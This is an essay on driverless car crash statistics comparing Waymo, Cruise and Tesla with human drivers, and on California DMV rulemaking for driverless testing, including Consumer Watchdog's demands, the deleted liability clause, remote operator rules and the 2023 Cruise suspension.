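Since 2020 Waymo has carried passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so researchers can now count actual crashes. The strongest independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 through 2024, excluding freeways.

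Companies must report far smaller collisions than drivers normally report to the police, so the researchers read each account and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had two such crashes, the rates were about equal.

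Waymo's own figures are more favorable. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company also starts from police records, but it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes.

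For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 for a wider urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than either figure, but how much lower depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with.

Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a Waymo study of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were almost as large when compared with recent human-driven cars that had modern safety aids.

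Part of the advantage in injuries is unrelated to driving, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty and fewer people were there to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports from all operators and estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injuries. Jang's comparison with a national sample of police-reported crashes does not use mileage, so it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often, but it does show that they crash differently. In the more serious rear-end collisions, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them.

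These findings do not establish that driverless cars in general are safe. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies did not publish the necessary mileage. Chen and Shladover, two Berkeley researchers, compared driverless cars with Uber's human drivers in San Francisco. They found a lower crash rate for Waymo's cars and a higher one for Cruise's, but considered the samples too small for firm conclusions. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

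Having a person aboard has not guaranteed a good safety record either. Chen and Shladover found that autonomous cars with test drivers crashed about as often as Uber's drivers did. Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the service's crash rate at about one every 57,000 miles, while Tesla estimates that human drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The two figures may not count the same kinds of collision, and 14 crashes is a small sample.

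The ideal test of Simpson's argument would compare Waymo's driverless cars with the same cars on the same roads with an attentive person in the driver's seat. These studies instead compare them with the average for human drivers, including those who are drunk or distracted. But Teoh and colleagues' data suggest that a backup driver would have had few chances to help. They judged that the Waymo car was not the main cause of 54 of the 64 crashes, and in 28 of them it was standing still.

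## Testing with nobody in the car

In September 2016, the DMV first proposed to allow driverless testing, nine months after it released a draft that excluded driverless cars. Under the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2016), a company could apply for a separate permit to test cars with no driver inside. The company had to cite local ordinances or resolutions that specified where and in what conditions the cars could operate, so a city could keep them out by not passing one.

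The formal proposal of March 2017 kept the permit but removed this veto. Companies would have to notify local authorities and coordinate the tests with them. In October the DMV dropped the coordination requirement too and asked only for written notice.

The 2016 draft also set stricter conditions for letting the public use a driverless car. The manufacturer had to hold a driverless testing permit, file at least one disengagement report covering a full year, and certify that it had dealt with the causes of the disengagements. This resembled the waiting period Simpson had proposed in 2014 but improved on it, because the company also had to fix what had gone wrong. The final rules instead required the company to summarize its testing and certify that it was satisfied the car was safe.

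### Why the DMV allowed it

The California DMV said in March 2017 that it had considered banning driverless tests. It decided against a ban for two reasons, neither of which shows that the cars were ready: the technology was advancing rapidly, and the DMV wanted to begin testing vehicles "that could provide mobility options," the benefit that advocates for blind people had stressed at the workshops.

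The department also dropped the third-party driving test from its 2015 draft. Commenters at two workshops had said that such a test could hardly assure safety, and the DMV concluded that it could not write pass/fail criteria that every tester would apply the same way. A road test also reveals little about rare failures. Google's cars disengaged so seldom that most would probably have passed a test lasting an hour or two. Independent experts could have reviewed the companies' test results instead, as the Assembly Committee on Transportation had suggested in 2012, but the DMV let the companies judge their own results.

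### The legal basis for the permit

Subdivision (b) of Section 38750 requires a driver in every test car. The Eno Center for Transportation, a research group, noted in *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* that the first state laws, several of them copied almost word for word from California's, were based on the assumption that someone would be behind the wheel.

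The DMV relied on the section's references to cars without a driver, which appear in the definition of an operator and in subdivision (e). According to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, these references showed that the Legislature also had cars without manual controls in mind.

This leaves some doubt, because subdivision (e) concerns applications under subdivision (c), which the DMV otherwise treated as the law on public use. One could argue that the Legislature wanted companies to test with a driver and to remove the driver only after the DMV had approved the car for the public. But that reading would let passengers ride in a driverless car that the company's own employees had never been allowed to test without a driver on a public road. Subdivision (c) also prohibits any operation outside subdivision (b) without the DMV's approval, and a driverless test can count as a limited operation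 that the department approves.

The DMV's summary of public comments records no challenge to the department's power to issue the permits, although commenters disputed its authority on other points. Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of trial lawyers, argued that the department could not let test drivers break traffic laws for safety reasons. Waymo found a contradiction in the October 2017 text, which still defined an autonomous test vehicle as one that needed a human test driver. The DMV fixed this by adding "or a remote operator."

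The Legislature also had a chance to object, but it passed Senate Bill 145, which removed the 180-day delay for driverless applications and required only that the DMV wait 30 days after giving public notice of its new rules. Governor Brown signed the bill, which amended Section 38750, in October 2017, while the driverless proposal was open for comment.

### What Consumer Watchdog asked for

In April 2017 Consumer Watchdog told the DMV that the testing rules could take effect with some amendments. The group now accepted tests without a driver if the company met certain conditions first. This was softer than Simpson's position in 2015, when he wanted to ban any car that a licensed driver could not control. But the group called the rules for public use "premature and irresponsible" and wanted the department to withhold them, except for a section on advertising.

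The table sets its demands beside the DMV's answers.

| Demand | DMV's decision | DMV's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A city must approve tests on its streets without a steering wheel or test driver | Refused; companies give written notice | Section 38750 gives the power of approval to the DMV |
| A company must report on at least a year of testing with a backup driver before it tests without one | Refused | Companies drive very different distances in a year, so the period is arbitrary |
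| The DMV must receive technical data and video from crashes and post them online | Refused | Technical data could reveal trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Companies must file disengagement reports every quarter | Refused; reports stay annual | More frequent reports would burden companies |
| Manufacturers may not describe a car in terms that make it seem autonomous when it is not | Adopted | Already part of the DMV's own proposal |

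The DMV refused to require local approval, saying the law did not authorize such a process. But its own 2016 draft had depended on local ordinances and resolutions, and it could have kept local consent as a condition of its own approval. There were stronger practical reasons to refuse. Companies complained that they would have to deal with hundreds of local governments, and a car crossing a metropolitan area can pass through several cities in one trip. In October, transportation officials from Los Angeles, San Jose, Oakland and San Francisco asked only for a chance to object to the time and location of a test, but the DMV refused that too.

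The department had a point about the year of reports, because one company could drive a few miles in a year and another hundreds of thousands, and both would satisfy Simpson's condition. Either a minimum distance or a maximum rate of serious failures would have resolved this objection, but the DMV proposed neither.

The reason for withholding crash data applied better to some records than to others. Sensor logs may show a competitor how the software works, but video of a public street usually reveals much less about it and can settle what happened in a crash. The DMV noted that its crash form resembled the public reports police use. But a police officer normally has no stake in the crash, while the company filling out the DMV's form may be responsible for it.

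### Standards that did not exist

Consumer Watchdog's main argument against the rules for public use was that they relied on federal safety standards, which still did not cover self-driving technology. Manufacturers had to certify that their cars met those standards. Simpson called the regulations "a meaningless house of cards."

The DMV answered that Section 38750 did not require it to wait for federal rules, and it pointed to its own protections. A manufacturer had to certify that its car would obey traffic laws, describe how it had tested the car, and certify that it was satisfied with the results. A car that did not meet existing federal standards, for example because it lacked required controls, also needed an exemption from NHTSA. But those standards regulated the vehicle's equipment, so meeting them did not show that the software drove well.

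Simpson warned in April 2017 that federal policy was too uncertain to build on. Events supported his warning within six months, when a change in that policy removed a requirement from California's rules. The 2016 draft had required companies to certify that they followed NHTSA's guidance for automated vehicles. The March 2017 proposal instead asked for a copy of the 15-point assessment letter that the guidance told companies to send to NHTSA. In September NHTSA replaced the guidance and made the assessment voluntary. The DMV then asked for a copy only if the company had already published one.

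Other commenters asked the DMV to set performance benchmarks and have a third party check them. The department replied that this would require it to take over NHTSA's role. This refusal was defensible, as were its refusals of the driving test and the year of reports, but together they left the DMV with no measure of safe driving to apply when a company sought approval. It could still refuse a permit, but it would have to rely mostly on the company's own account.

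When the revised text appeared in October, Consumer Watchdog again said the changes would weaken safety protections. But the group welcomed a standard form for disengagement reports and the rule on advertising. It wanted the advertising rule because it blamed Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" for deaths.

### The General Motors clause

The October text also changed who would be responsible for a crash. In 2016 the DMV had proposed that a company testing driverless cars assume "any and all responsibility" for liability. The California DMV's *Modified Express Terms* (2017) limited that responsibility to damages from collisions in which the company's technology was at fault. For cars in public use, a new version of section 228.28 made the manufacturer responsible only if the owner had maintained the car to the manufacturer's specifications and any modifications affecting the technology also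 met those specifications.

Court and Simpson attacked the clause in Consumer Watchdog's *DMV Overreached* (2017), a November 14 letter to the DMV and the state's transportation secretary. They traced it to an April letter from Paul Hemmersbaugh, a General Motors lawyer and former NHTSA general counsel, and called the two texts "virtually identical." That was somewhat exaggerated, because General Motors wanted to exclude any car modified without the manufacturer's consent, while the DMV's version covered only modifications that affected the self-driving technology. The maintenance condition, which worried the group most, was much the same in both.

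The letter gave the example of an owner who fails to wipe mud off a sensor. If the software then caused a crash for an unrelated reason, the manufacturer could still cite the mud to deny responsibility. The objection was sound, because the clause as the letter quoted it did not require the poor maintenance to have caused the crash. Court and Simpson also argued that Section 38750 did not let the DMV decide liability and that this was a matter for the courts. They warned of a lawsuit if the department kept the clause.

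Consumer Attorneys of California also objected, calling the clause "a gross overreach." So did two other consumer groups and insurers' associations that feared the clause would influence juries. AutoConnectedCar's *CA DMV Deletes GM/Cruise’s Anti-Liability Clause in Self-Driving Regs* noted that these groups were "rarely on the same page." Waymo separately asked the DMV to delete the liability provision for test cars.

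On November 30 the DMV deleted both provisions. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text*, it agreed with the many commenters who said existing law had well-established principles for assigning fault. It also deleted a sentence that made owners responsible for running the latest software, and instead required manufacturers to tell owners about updates.

Simpson called the deletion "a major victory for consumers." It was the clearest success of the group's campaign on the 2017 rules, although the group shared it with organizations that had more influence over insurance and liability law. But the deletion also meant that companies testing driverless cars no longer had to promise in advance to pay for crashes their technology caused, so an injured person would have to establish responsibility under ordinary law.

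### The rules of February 2018

To test without a driver, a company had to meet the following main conditions:

- give local authorities written notice of the roads, days and times of the tests, the number and type of vehicles, and the conditions in which they could drive;
- certify that the car could operate without a driver at level 4 or 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, which means that it does not depend on a person to take over;
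- monitor the car continuously and maintain a two-way link between its passengers and a remote operator;
- train its remote operators and make one available to the police whenever the car was operating;
- give the police and other emergency workers a plan for dealing with the car, including how to move it off the road;
- meet federal safety standards or have an exemption from NHTSA.

The $5 million insurance requirement also applied, and companies could not charge passengers a fare. The DMV said it wanted safety, not money, to motivate the tests. An application for up to ten cars cost $3,600, and the department had ten days to tell the company whether it was complete. The company had to file a revised application before moving the cars to a new area or type of road, or raising their top speed by more than 15 mph.

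For public use, the manufacturer had to certify that it had tested the car and was satisfied it was safe, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. A car that did not need a driver also had to have a communication link to a remote operator. Traffic Technology Today's *California DMV approves new rules for testing AVs without human drivers* reports that the rules excluded trucks and other commercial vehicles, which the DMV was studying with the Highway Patrol.

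### The "video game" charge

On the day the state released the rules, Consumer Watchdog warned that they would turn testing into "a deadly video game." Simpson said a remote operator would "monitor and attempt to control the robot car from afar." These descriptions suggest someone at a screen steering a car through traffic, with the danger that the connection might lag or fail.

The rules allowed that arrangement but did not require it. A remote operator had to hold the proper license, supervise the car continuously and be able to talk to its passengers. The operator "may also have the ability" to drive the car or bring it to a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop. Uber asked the DMV to confirm that neither ability was mandatory, and the department pointed to the word "may." The operator could even be inside the car, because the October 2017 revision replaced "not inside" the vehicle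 with not in the driver's seat.

Simpson had therefore described the less worrying part of the problem. The rule also allowed a company to use an operator who could see the car heading for a pedestrian but had no means of stopping it. When one commenter asked the DMV to require some form of human intervention during the early years, the department again cited the optional wording. The driverless permit section also did not limit how many cars one person could supervise, and the company only had to explain how it would monitor them all.

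The DMV relied instead on the car itself, which at level 4 or 5 has to reach a minimal risk condition without help when its driving system fails. This is a reasonable design, since a remote operator could rarely react in time to prevent a crash. But it works only if the car detects the problem and responds safely.

### After the first permit

The DMV issued its first driverless testing permit in October 2018, to Waymo. The most serious test of the rules came five years later in San Francisco, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. It braked but still hit her. It then tried to pull over, a maneuver designed to make the situation safer after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her further. A person in the driver's seat might well have realized that she was under the car, while a remote operator would have had only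 seconds to understand what had happened and stop the car.

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use. Cruise could still test with a driver in the seat. In its suspension order, the DMV said the video Cruise had shown officials at a meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that the company had not mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal regulators a false report of the crash.

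These events strengthened Consumer Watchdog's case for mandatory crash video more than any of its own arguments had. The DMV had refused the demand in 2017, and six years later it had to depend on what a company chose to show and explain. The events also supported the DMV's decision to keep its discretion to act against an unreasonable risk, rather than suspend testing automatically after every accident as some commenters had wanted. It used that discretion within weeks, and it had not grounded other companies' cars over crashes that were not their fault.

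The 2026 rules let the DMV request crash footage, which is part of what the group asked for, but the public still does not get the video that Simpson wanted online. The DMV can request only the 30 seconds before a collision, so the footage would not have shown the dragging. The DMV's March 2017 proposal would have required cars in public use to record for at least five seconds after a crash, or until they stopped. The department deleted this requirement to match the wording of SB 1298, although State Farm, San Francisco and the trial lawyers objected.

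California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024. Starting in July 2026, the law lets police officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also requires the car to have a voice link so that emergency workers beside it can speak to a remote human operator.
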